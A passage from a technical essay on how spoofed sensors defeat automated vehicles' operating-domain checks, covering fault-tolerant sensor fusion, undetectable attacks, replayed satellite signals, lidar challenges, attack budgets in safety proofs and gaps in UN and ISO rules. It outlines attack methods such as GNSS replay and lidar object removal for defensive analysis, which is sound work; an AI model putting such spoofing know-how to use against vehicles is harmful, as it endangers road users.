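In the first case, the attacker gains nothing by falsifying the third sensor. In the second, the one false reading would raise a plain average to 14, well inside the boundary. The M function discards that reading, but the two honest ones still allow a position of −1, so the check refuses. The sensors' limited accuracy causes this false rejection; three honest readings of 1 would have given the same result.

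The vehicle can avoid such rejections by staying away from the boundary. Any two sensors include at least one that is honest, and no point in an honest interval is more than 4 metres from the true position. The check therefore always accepts a vehicle that is 4 metres or more inside the domain, whatever the falsified sensor reports.

In the third case, the attacker has falsified two sensors and outvoted the honest one. The readings can't reveal this, because a vehicle at 6 metres with one sensor falsified to −5 would produce the same three numbers, and "inside" would then be right. The method's guarantee covers only one falsified sensor, so the wrong answer here does not violate it.

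A less obvious weakness of the M function is that a tiny change in one reading can greatly change its result. With readings of 4, 1 and −3, the first two intervals overlap from 2 to 3, and the second and third just touch at −1. The result runs from −1 to 3, so the check refuses. If the third reading drops by a centimetre, the second and third intervals no longer touch, the result shrinks to 2 to 3, and the check accepts. Both decisions are justified if at most one sensor is false, but an attacker who controls the third sensor could switch the vehicle in and out of its fallback with very small changes to that reading.

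*Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* also describes the S function of Schmid and Schossmaier, which avoids these jumps. Its lower limit is the (*f* + 1)th largest of the lower ends, and its upper limit is the (*f* + 1)th smallest of the upper ends. In this example it gives −1 to 3 both before and after the change. The check then refuses the vehicle both times, but this means rejecting a vehicle that the M function could have certified.

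Both functions require knowing how accurate an honest sensor is. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) presents a method that does not. With *q* of *N* sensors attacked, it scores every group of *N* − *q* sensors by how far their readings differ from the group's average. In the first row of the table, the pair 6 and 5 has the best score, so the estimate is their average, 5.5. The method still requires *N* − 2*q* ≥ 1, so that every group contains at least one honest sensor. The estimate may be good enough for steering, but a domain check also requires knowing how wrong it could be, and that depends on how accurate the honest sensors are.

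### Detecting a false reading and correcting for it

A check needs three sensors to withstand one falsified sensor only if it has to avoid both kinds of error. To see why, suppose a vehicle has *n* sensors and is far enough from the boundary that every honest sensor puts it on the correct side. The attacker can falsify up to *s* of the sensors, and the check accepts when at least *k* of the *n* indicate "inside".

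- If the vehicle is outside, at most *s* sensors indicate "inside", so the check avoids false acceptance when *k* ≥ *s* + 1.
- If the vehicle is inside, at least *n* − *s* sensors indicate "inside", so the check avoids false rejection when *k* ≤ *n* − *s*.

A value of *k* that satisfies both conditions exists only if *n* ≥ 2*s* + 1. A designer who cares only about false acceptance can require all the sensors to agree, and then *n* ≥ *s* + 1 is enough. If two sensors are falsified, the designer then needs three sensors in total instead of five.

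A single honest sensor can therefore prevent a false acceptance. In the third row of the table, a check that required all three sensors to indicate "inside" would have refused because of the reading of −5. But it would also have refused in the first row, where the vehicle was well inside its domain and the attacker had falsified one sensor. Anyone who can falsify one sensor can stop a vehicle that uses this check, and stopping vehicles was all the San Francisco cone protesters wanted to do.

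*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) connects the difference between detecting and correcting attacks to error-correcting codes, which let a receiver notice or repair damaged digital messages. A code works because any two valid messages differ in several places. Sensor readings can have the same property. If a system's readings still determine its state after any θ sensors are removed, then without an attack, any two different states give different readings on at least θ + 1 sensors. Attacks on up to θ sensors can therefore be detected, but they can be corrected only if they falsify fewer than (θ + 1)/2 sensors.

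Their example has five sensors, two of them falsified, and θ = 3. Two possible states give the same reading on sensor 1 and different readings on the other four. After the attack, sensors 2 and 3 match the first state, and sensors 4 and 5 match the second. The readings therefore fit either the first state with sensors 4 and 5 falsified or the second state with sensors 2 and 3 falsified.

If one of those states is inside the operating domain and the other outside, the check can show that an attack is under way but not where the vehicle is. It should presumably start the fallback. This protects the vehicle only to the extent that the fallback is safe, and the fallback has to work even though the spoofed sensors have not been identified.

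### Recovering the state from readings over time

The sensors on a real vehicle measure different things, so counting votes is too simple. Fawzi and colleagues use a standard model from control theory:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here *x*(*t*) is the state at time *t*, such as position and speed. The matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and *C* describes what each sensor measures. The attack *e*(*t*) is zero for honest sensors and can be anything for the others. A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state when there is no attack.

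A system's state can be recovered despite up to *s* falsified sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2*s* sensors are removed (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013, *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*).

The factor of two arises because an attacker needs two competing explanations of the same data. Suppose two states can each explain the readings if at most *s* sensors are falsified, possibly a different set for each state. The readings from the sensors outside both sets must be consistent with both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they are not enough, the attacker can choose two states that those sensors cannot distinguish, and falsify half of the other sensors to make the wrong state fit.

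Recovery is therefore impossible when half or more of the sensors are falsified. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems can recover from the largest number of falsified sensors this limit allows, which is one out of three or four, and two out of five or six.

"Almost all" is less reassuring for vehicles than it sounds, because it refers to systems whose matrices could contain any numbers. Real sensors leave exact zeros in *C*, since a speedometer, for example, does not measure position. Suppose a car drives along a straight road at constant speed with one satellite receiver and two speed sensors. The car cannot cope with a falsified receiver, even though it has three sensors. The speed sensors show how far the car has moved but not where it started, so a false position that has been 50 metres off since the car was switched on is consistent with both of them. With three independent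 position sensors, the car could correct for one false reading.

If the car knew its true position before the attack began, speed sensors would still expose a sudden jump of 50 metres in its reported position. A slow drift is harder to catch when the software has to tolerate ordinary errors. Speed sensors can also be attacked. Shoukry and Tabuada cite earlier work on falsifying the speed measurements of anti-lock brakes, which could make a driver lose control.

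The condition depends on several simplifications: the model is linear, the honest sensors have no noise (in these two papers), and the attacker keeps to the same set of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues justify the last by arguing that taking control of a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. That seems right for someone who breaks into sensors over a network, but it is less convincing for roadside attacks, since a car at 60 km/h could pass from a projected sign to a false lidar object within seconds.

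Mishra and colleagues allow for noise. In their simplest example, three noisy sensors measure one quantity and an attacker controls one of them. Even honest sensors now disagree slightly, so a small disagreement does not prove an attack. The software looks for two sensors whose readings stay consistent with their combined estimate over a long enough period. Mishra and colleagues show that the resulting average error is essentially the best that anyone could guarantee, because an attacker can always make the attacked sensors useless by setting their readings to zero. But a limit on the long-run average does not limit the error at any particular moment, including the moment when a vehicle crosses a boundary.

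Reaching these limits can take a lot of computation. The best method in theory searches for the smallest set of falsified sensors that could explain the readings. Fawzi and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Finding out how many falsified sensors a given system can tolerate may take 2<sup>p</sup> matrix calculations for *p* sensors, which is a manageable 1,024 for ten sensors but about 10<sup>30</sup> for a hundred. A faster approximate method may correct fewer falsified sensors than the slow one, but no method can exceed the limit.

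### Attacks that no monitor can detect

The car with the 50-metre error is an example of what Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, call an undetectable attack, in which the readings are the same as those the system would produce in normal operation from some other starting state. By the earlier argument about identical readings, no check of these readings can determine whether there is an attack at all.

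Making an attack undetectable in this sense is much harder than making one that goes unnoticed. Apollo did not detect FusionRipper, but LD3 detected it from the lane lines, which Apollo did not use to check its position.

Pasqualetti and colleagues compare static and dynamic monitors. A static monitor examines the readings at each instant separately. A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how the system can move from one instant to the next. If all of a car's position sensors shift by 100 metres within a tenth of a second, a static monitor raises no alarm because the readings still agree. A dynamic monitor can detect the shift because no car moves at 1,000 metres per second. Static monitors also miss every attack that changes only the system's motion, because the readings at each instant are genuine. Dynamic monitors can detect some of these attacks, and they may need fewer sensors.

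The factor of two also applies here. There is an attack on *k* components that a monitor cannot trace to those components if and only if there is an attack on at most 2*k* components that it cannot detect at all. These components include parts of the physical process as well as sensors.

Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that any attack that is undetectable in a noise-free system is also undetectable in a noisy one, and that noise gives the attacker further room to hide. But they assume an attacker who knows the whole system and its true state at every moment, which the team at White Sands did not. The theory shows which attacks a monitor cannot be guaranteed to detect, but not how often an attacker could carry them out.

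### Sensors that fail together

These results all take the number of falsified sensors as given. A designer with three sensors may assume that an attacker will falsify only one, but whether that assumption holds depends on what the sensors have in common.

Xiao and colleagues observe that comparing sensors with one another, as many papers on sensor attacks recommend, depends on some of them being honest. They suggest this is often true even for sensors of the same type, because different models of motion sensor usually resonate at different sound frequencies, so a tone that disturbs one may not affect another. They propose building several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that at least one keeps working during an attack. This would also be simpler than adding motion sensors to a drone, which requires changing its circuit board and flight control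 software.

But redundancy does not help if the same interference reaches every sensor. Xiao and colleagues give the example of electrical interference, which can spread along wires to all the redundant sensors. One false satellite transmission causes false readings in every receiver that locks onto it, so three receivers on one roof count as a single sensor against this attack. If a vehicle has two receivers and a lidar locator, one transmission can produce the readings in the third row of the table, where the honest lidar is in the minority.

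Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to falsify any one sensor succeeds 10% of the time, and an attacker needs to falsify two out of three. If the attempts are independent, at least two succeed 2.8% of the time. If the attempts on two of the sensors always succeed or fail together, the figure is 10%, the same as for a single sensor.

Using different types of sensor defeats many attacks. For example, a projected image of a pedestrian appears to a camera but has no depth for a lidar to measure. However, in 2021 researchers designed a single physical object that deceived a car's camera and lidar together. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar's point cloud, so sensors that work on different physical principles can still share a weakness. Both sensors may even measure the object accurately, while the software that interprets the measurements makes the error.

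If a car has only those two sensors, such an object falsifies all of its evidence about the obstacle, and the car can neither detect nor correct the error. A third sensor would help only if the object did not mislead it too. Researchers have rarely tested attacks against sensor fusion, so it is hard to judge how common such objects could be.

Sensor fusion can also undo the benefit of honest sensors. Xiao and colleagues describe research on software that combines a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer to estimate a device's orientation. Falsifying one sensor was enough to change the combined result, because the software let that sensor dominate. The theory of redundancy shows what some method could do with the readings, but a particular filter may do much worse.

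### Signed signals and replay

Authentication restricts the attacker in a different way, by letting a receiver verify where a signal came from. Europe's Galileo satellites sign the navigation messages on their civil signal, and a receiver can check the signature. This blocks attacks that use invented satellite data, because an attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for it.

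Signing satellite navigation messages does not prevent a replay attack, in which an attacker records genuine signals and retransmits them. The signature covers the message's content, but the receiver calculates its position from the message's arrival time. If an antenna inside an approved zone picks up the signals from all the satellites and an attacker retransmits them to a vehicle outside it, every signal arrives with the same extra delay. The receiver absorbs this delay into its clock error and computes the antenna's position instead of its own. The signatures are all valid, and a check that relies on this position reports that the vehicle is inside the zone.

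A good independent clock would limit the damage. If the antenna is 3 kilometres away, the signals take at least 10 microseconds to arrive, and a receiver that knows the time to within 1 microsecond can detect that delay. It would miss a delay of less than 1 microsecond, or about 300 metres of distance, so a simple replay could still move its position by up to that much. An error of that size may be tolerable for a drone kept several kilometres from an airport, but it is too large for keeping a car in its lane.

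An attacker who can delay each satellite's signal separately has more freedom, because the position no longer has to be that of the antenna. The signatures remain valid in this case too. But the attacker can only add delay, so the clock check still limits how much closer any satellite can seem to be.

Signatures also protect only the conditions that depend on the signed signal. The light that reaches a camera from a pedestrian carries no signature. A road authority could in principle put a signed code on its speed limit signs, but an attacker could copy the code or move a genuine sign to another road. To prevent this, the code would have to include the sign's location, and the car would need a trustworthy position to check it against.

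### Challenges from active sensors

Lidar and radar are active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. They can defend against replay by varying the signal unpredictably, so that a recording of an earlier echo will not match. Newer lidars do this by varying the intervals between pulses.

Pasqualetti and colleagues analyse a related defence, in which a monitor adds a secret test signal to the system it is checking. This detects a replay attack, in which the attacker replaces the current readings with old ones, because the old readings contain no response to the test signal. A more capable attacker adds an error to the genuine readings instead. In a linear system, the response to the test signal then comes through unchanged, and the error is as hard to detect as it was without the test, even if the attacker does not know the signal. In the worst case, therefore, a monitor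 with a test signal is no better than a dynamic monitor without one.

A mirror that redirects a lidar's pulses has a similar effect, even though a lidar is not a linear system of this kind. The lidar receives a genuine echo but computes the wrong position from it.

An attacker can also wait for the challenge and then answer it, as in the 2015 relay attack on lidar, but this cannot make a false object appear closer than the attack device. An unpredictable challenge therefore protects best against false objects right in front of the vehicle, which are the most likely to cause hard braking, and protects less when an attack device is close by.

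To counter removal attacks, the domain check must also require evidence that the road is clear, instead of treating a direction without a valid echo as empty. Rejecting false pulses doesn't help without this rule, because an attacker can hide a pedestrian without answering the challenge correctly, as long as the true echo gets lost.

Cameras and satellite receivers transmit nothing, so they cannot issue a challenge. On many vehicles, the camera is also the only sensor that reads speed limit signs and lane lines.

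## What a safety guarantee must assume about attackers

Some of a vehicle's sensors will remain vulnerable to spoofing no matter how many a designer adds, so a safety claim must state how much spoofing the vehicle can withstand. Developers can measure how often an operating-domain check fails in ordinary driving, but that rate is a poor guide to how often it fails when an attacker is trying to make it fail.

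### How each kind of error contributes to harm

Every trip falls into one of the four combinations of true state and answer, if the check gives one answer per trip. The probability of harm, P(H), is therefore a sum of four terms. In each term, the first word is the true state and the second is the answer of the check:

P(H) = P(in, in) · P(H | in, in) + P(in, out) · P(H | in, out) + P(out, in) · P(H | out, in) + P(out, out) · P(H | out, out)

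Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 trip in 100 leaves the operating domain. The check misses 1 exit in 10,000 and wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 of the trips that stay inside.

| True state | Answer | Trips per billion | Chance of harm on such a trip | Harms per billion trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | Inside | 989 million | 1 in 10 million | 99 |
| Inside | Outside | 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
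| Outside | Inside | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| Outside | Outside | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

False acceptance is by far the most dangerous outcome for a single trip, but it causes less than 5% of the 219 harms because it is rare. A designer looking at this table would probably work on the fallback first.

If an attacker picks one trip, lures the vehicle out of its domain and has a 50% chance of hiding the exit, the chance of harm on that trip is about 1 in 200, some 23,000 times the average. Attacking one trip in a million this way would add only 5 harms per billion trips, but attacking one in 10,000 would add 500, more than all the other causes together. Ordinary driving data cannot show which attack rate is right, and the rate would probably rise once a method had worked.

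### One miss in 10,000

The miss rate in the table is an average over the exits that a vehicle happens to meet. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make the averaging explicit when they define the error rate of a neural network:

G = Σ<sub>x</sub> 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O<sub>p</sub>(x)

N(x) is the network's answer to input *x*, and f(x) is the right answer. The bracket equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. O<sub>p</sub>(x) is the operational profile, the probability that input *x* comes up in use. Bensalem and colleagues note that G equals the expected probability that a system fails on a random demand, which is a measure in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics.

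An attacker chooses which demand to place on the check. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common kinds of exit, and the check catches all of them except one, say a worn lane line in low sun on a wet bend. In ordinary driving, it misses 1 in 10,000 exits. If an attacker knows about this gap and waits at the bend for a car in those conditions, the same check misses every time, because the attacker has put all the weight in O<sub>p</sub> on one input.

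Even if the misses are scattered at random, with no weak spot to find, an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed eventually gets through. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss in 10,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%.

Spoofing makes an average miss rate even less informative, because the attacker can also create sensor readings that never occur in ordinary driving and so have no weight in the average. More testing under ordinary conditions doesn't fix this. To support a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, a developer needs about 30,000 exits from the operating domain without a miss, but even a million exits would be sampled from ordinary driving rather than from the conditions an attacker would create.

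A figure that holds against an attacker has to replace the average with a maximum. If B is the attack budget, the set of everything that the guarantee allows an attacker to do, the relevant miss rate is:

max over a ∈ B of P(c(y) = inside | x ∉ D, a)

For the check with one weak spot, this is 1 as soon as the budget allows the attacker to choose the place.

### The guarantee with its premises written out

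The original guarantee was "if *x* ∈ *D*, the system stays safe". With attackers in the picture, normal operation inside *D* has to be safe under every attack in B, or a hidden pedestrian defeats the guarantee without any error by the domain check. Granted that, the system stays safe if:

1. the true state *x* is in *D*;
2. the attack *a* is in B;
3. under every attack in B, the check returns "inside" only when *x* is in *D*;
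4. under every attack in B, the fallback reaches a safe state even when the check has triggered it wrongly.

The check must be sound even when *x* is in *D*, because the vehicle may later leave *D* and depends on the check to detect this. A check cannot falsely accept a vehicle that is inside *D*, but an unsound one could do so after the vehicle leaves. A sound check would instead trigger a fallback, which must also be safe outside *D*.

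Evidence that a vehicle is in its operating domain must come from something other than the vehicle's own domain check, because that check is what the attacker deceives. Other sources include a road authority's record of closures, a roadside camera or a fence. A shuttle that physically cannot leave a walled depot needs no position check. A remote operator is less helpful if they see the road through the vehicle's own cameras, since the attacker may deceive those too.

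An attack budget is a claim about attackers and their equipment, so testing the vehicle cannot confirm it, but published attacks can refute it. A budget based on the number of false lidar points that attackers could inject in 2020 would have been far too small by 2024. Physical limits, such as how fast a laser can fire without overheating, are a better basis because they change more slowly. A developer can also pay a team to attack the vehicle, and set a date when the budget expires unless the team has tried again.

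A budget that counts sensors also needs evidence that one attack cannot reach several of them.

Mathematics can prove a simple check sound, as it does for combining three position intervals when at most one is false. Learned checks are much harder to prove sound. Bensalem and colleagues observe that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned components. The formal methods they review can handle only networks with a limited number of neurons, or changes to a limited number of inputs. They propose that developers instead seek statistical guarantees, after finding and repairing as many failures as they can. That is sensible for ordinary error, but a statistical guarantee weighted by an operational profile gives little weight to rare conditions, such as a wet bend, and an attacker can choose to act in those conditions.

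Learned checks must still withstand attackers who know the defence. PercepGuard, for example, caught most umbrella attacks until the attackers adapted to it. Only results against adapted attacks are evidence of whether a check is sound, and even a good result shows only that one team failed to defeat it.

**The fallback.** Developers can test this premise by triggering the fallback when nothing is wrong. They have to do this where a needless stop would do the most harm, such as just past a bend in a motorway tunnel, because the 1 in 100,000 in the table is an average over places and an attacker would choose a more dangerous one. They also have to test the fallback while the spoofing continues, because the drones that hovered relative to a false position were already in their fail-safe mode.

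### Domains defined by what a vehicle can monitor

Some domain conditions are useless to a vehicle because it cannot observe them. University of York researchers advise that if a vehicle's cameras work poorly in bright, slanting sunlight, the written domain should include lighting conditions. The same reasoning would also require a condition that nobody is projecting images onto the road, but no vehicle has a sensor that can check this.

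*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) formalizes the problem of specifying a system's operating domain. An algorithm examines the system and derives assumptions about its surroundings, so engineers don't have to write the domain by hand. The assumptions must be strong enough to guarantee that the system operates correctly, and the system must be able to monitor them efficiently while it runs.

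Suppose a car is safe on a street as long as no child is standing behind a parked van. The car cannot see behind the van, so it cannot monitor this condition. It can monitor a stricter one, that nothing blocks its view within its stopping distance. This shrinks the domain by excluding many safe situations, since most parked vans have no child behind them, but the car can now check every remaining condition.

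In *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, Torfah, Xie, Seshia and colleagues (2022) apply a related idea to systems whose inner workings are unknown. They learn a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its operating domain. An algorithm looks for cases the current monitor gets wrong and uses them to improve it. They try the method on a case study in automated driving.

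Neither paper is about falsified sensors, and whether the approach covers them depends on whether the domain is a set of true states or a set of sensor readings. If it is a set of true states, the monitor has to infer the state from readings, and a spoofed reading breaks the inference as before. If it is a set of readings, false acceptance is impossible by definition, because the monitor can check the readings directly. But the proof of normal operation becomes harder, because it must show that the vehicle is safe in every true state that could have produced an accepted reading, including states that an attacker could disguise. For example, if "clear lane lines" is an accepted reading, the proof must cover a junction where stickers produce that reading.

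Monitorable domains account for conditions that a vehicle's sensors cannot detect, but not for conditions they measure incorrectly. They could be extended by including attacks in the simulated runs. The monitor might then learn to recognize the traces that some attacks leave, such as the scattered noise from a high-frequency removal attack. It could not learn to detect an attack that produces the same readings as an ordinary road.

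### Proofs about a model of the world

A more ambitious approach includes the system's surroundings in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of such approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

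A safety proof holds only relative to its world model. Suppose the model assumes that every position reading is within 2 metres of the truth. Even a flawless proof that the vehicle stays on its road would not cover a vehicle whose reading has been spoofed by 50 metres, because the model does not include spoofing.

Andrew Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. A strong guarantee about physical behaviour would need a model of everything that matters, which he considers far too complex to build for most serious threats. It would also need more detailed measurements of the starting conditions than anyone can make. Spoofing makes this second problem worse because an attacker deliberately interferes with the measurements.

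A defender of the programme can reply that the world model only has to include everything an attacker might do, without predicting what the attacker will do. The framework permits this because a world model may allow a range of outcomes. For example, an engineer who can't say what someone with a projector will display can let the camera image be anything, and then prove safety for every possible image.

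The price of a generous range is a timid vehicle. Suppose the budget lets an attacker hide any object that is more than *d* metres away from the car, while closer objects always stay visible. The car must then be able to stop within *d*. With half a second to react and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the highest safe speed follows from the formula for stopping distance:

| Objects stay visible within | Highest safe speed |
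|---|---|
| 20 m | 49 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h |
| 5 m | 20 km/h |
| 0 m | 0 km/h |

This guarantee does not depend on why an attacker would hide a pedestrian. As the last row shows, if the attacker can hide objects at any distance and no other sensor can detect them, the guarantee holds only for a parked car.

The reply therefore answers part of the objection. A bound on an attacker's abilities is still a claim about the physical world and can be wrong, but it assumes much less than a complete model of a street, and other researchers can try to disprove it. I expect this approach to work best for narrow properties such as stopping distance, where a few quantities decide the outcome. It is less useful for a property like "this sign is genuine", which no physical quantity determines.

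*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) is more cautious about such models, calling them "assurance boundaries rather than unquestionable ground truth". It proposes that each learned component carry a contract documenting its assumptions, such as sensor quality, the weather and the operating domain. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess, and a simpler, verified controller can take over. An attack budget would fit naturally into such a contract, but it would be hard to detect when an attacker exceeds it, because a well-made false reading would not trigger an "unknown".

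### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards voted for two instruments on automated driving that share most of their technical content. One is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and the other is a Global Technical Regulation, a template that each country decides whether to adopt (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

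The binding regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force and is still a draft, according to a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

Both instruments cover systems at Level 3 and above. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* lists what the manufacturer must describe in the operating domain, including geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other traffic. The system must do the whole driving task within that domain and have a safe fallback. To meet these requirements, it must detect when it leaves the domain, so the rules require a domain check at least in effect. The accompanying guidance addresses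 exits directly. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a negotiated text on operation outside the domain, in which "failure to meet the ODD conditions" replaced "violation".

The drafts set few numerical requirements. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The drafts don't require a manufacturer to show a particular miss rate for its domain check, either for chance misses or for those caused by an attack.

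Inside Global Tech reports that systems must incorporate cybersecurity, and that regulators will check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". Attacks using projected pedestrians and misleading stickers have appeared in published research for years, so they would be hard to call unforeseeable. A manufacturer could argue that nobody has yet used them against a car in public service.

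The general performance standard may matter more. It requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would ignore three small stickers at a junction and would see a pedestrian whom a laser has hidden from the lidar. The standard does not mention attackers, but a car that fails in either situation falls below it, whatever caused the error.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complains that this standard has no objective measure. It also objects to the flat requirement that the system "shall not cause collisions", partly because the requirement ignores limits such as obscured sensors. The complaint about measurement is fair, and the lack of a measure limits how much protection the standard gives. If nobody specifies which deceptions a careful driver would see through, whether they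 are tested depends on which scenarios the manufacturer chooses.

The rules also require the vehicle to record safety data, protected against tampering. That protection starts only once the data is written, so a recording made during a lidar attack would still show the empty road that the sensor falsely reported.

None of this applies to the cars in most of the road experiments. The Teslas that followed stickers and braked for projections had Level 2 systems, which fall under separate UN rules on driver assistance. Such systems "support – but do not replace – a driver", according to the text on EUR-Lex.

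### Rules in force on domain exits and on cybersecurity

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains an explicit check of the operating domain. The text reproduced by MarkLines allows the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and that physically separate oncoming traffic. The car may activate the system only when the listed conditions hold, and it must ask the driver to take over when one no longer holds. Regulation 157 refers manufacturers to Regulation 155 for protection against cyber-attacks.

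Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cybersecurity over a vehicle's life and to assess the risks to each vehicle type. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and two of them concern sensors. An attacker could send false messages, such as false satellite navigation messages, or manipulate the data a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor.

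The annex clearly covers a false satellite position, but it has no entry for a projected image, a false lane line or a scattered lidar echo. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and a regulator could read that phrase to include these attacks. But a manufacturer could argue in good faith that a sticker on the asphalt isn't a cyber threat, because it doesn't touch any electronic component and the camera records it correctly.

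ISO 21448 is the standard on the safety of the intended functionality. Bensalem and colleagues describe it as addressing hazards that arise without a malfunction, from limits in performance or an incomplete specification. A detector that mistakes a flat picture for a person has such a performance limit. The standard also covers weaknesses at the edge of the operating domain, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate misuse of the system.

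If a car brakes for a life-size person printed on the back of a bus, the error falls under ISO 21448. If someone projects the same picture to make the car brake, the standard's exclusion may apply, although the weakness and the repair are identical. A manufacturer that fixes the accidental case will often have reduced the risk from the deliberate one too, but it will not have looked for the worst case, because fixing the accidental one doesn't require it.

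UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is organised around the safety case and comes closer to joining the two subjects. The developer must argue that the product copes with leaving its operating domain and must also have a security plan, though the standard leaves most of the plan's content to the developer. ISO/TS 5083, an international specification from 2025, also combines the two subjects, for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. According to the scope BSI published under the title *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*, it gives guidance on design, testing and operation and "outlines cybersecurity considerations".

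| Rule | Must the system detect a domain exit? | Does it cover malicious falsification of the road scene? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 185 (draft) and its global template | Yes, in effect | Not by name, though the human-driver standard could |
| Regulation 157 | Yes, explicitly | Refers to Regulation 155 |
| Regulation 155 | No | Only as "any other relevant risk"; false satellite messages are listed |
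| ISO 21448 | Treats failures at the domain's limits as hazards | No, but it covers the same weakness when it shows by accident |
| UL 4600 | The safety case must address it | Through a security plan that the developer writes |

This is a gap between documents more than a legal freedom to ignore attackers. The engineers who write the domain check work from rules about weather, roads and faults, while the cybersecurity team works from a list of threats to electronics. A false scene on an ordinary road can go unaddressed because each team can reasonably argue that it is the other's responsibility.

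The way companies assemble their safety cases may widen the gap. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, criticise the common habit of writing the argument last. They cite a warning that developers who gather evidence first end up building the argument around whatever evidence they have. For an automated car, that evidence is mostly millions of kilometres driven without an attack. A team that wrote down the four premises at the start would notice that it had no evidence for the attack budget while it could still change the sensors.

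Regulators could address this in upcoming amendments to the UN instruments. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two further rounds, with interim drafts due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. The open items in its summary include connectivity and a common vocabulary for describing operating domains, but not falsified sensors. A requirement to state an attack budget alongside the operating domain would fit among these items.
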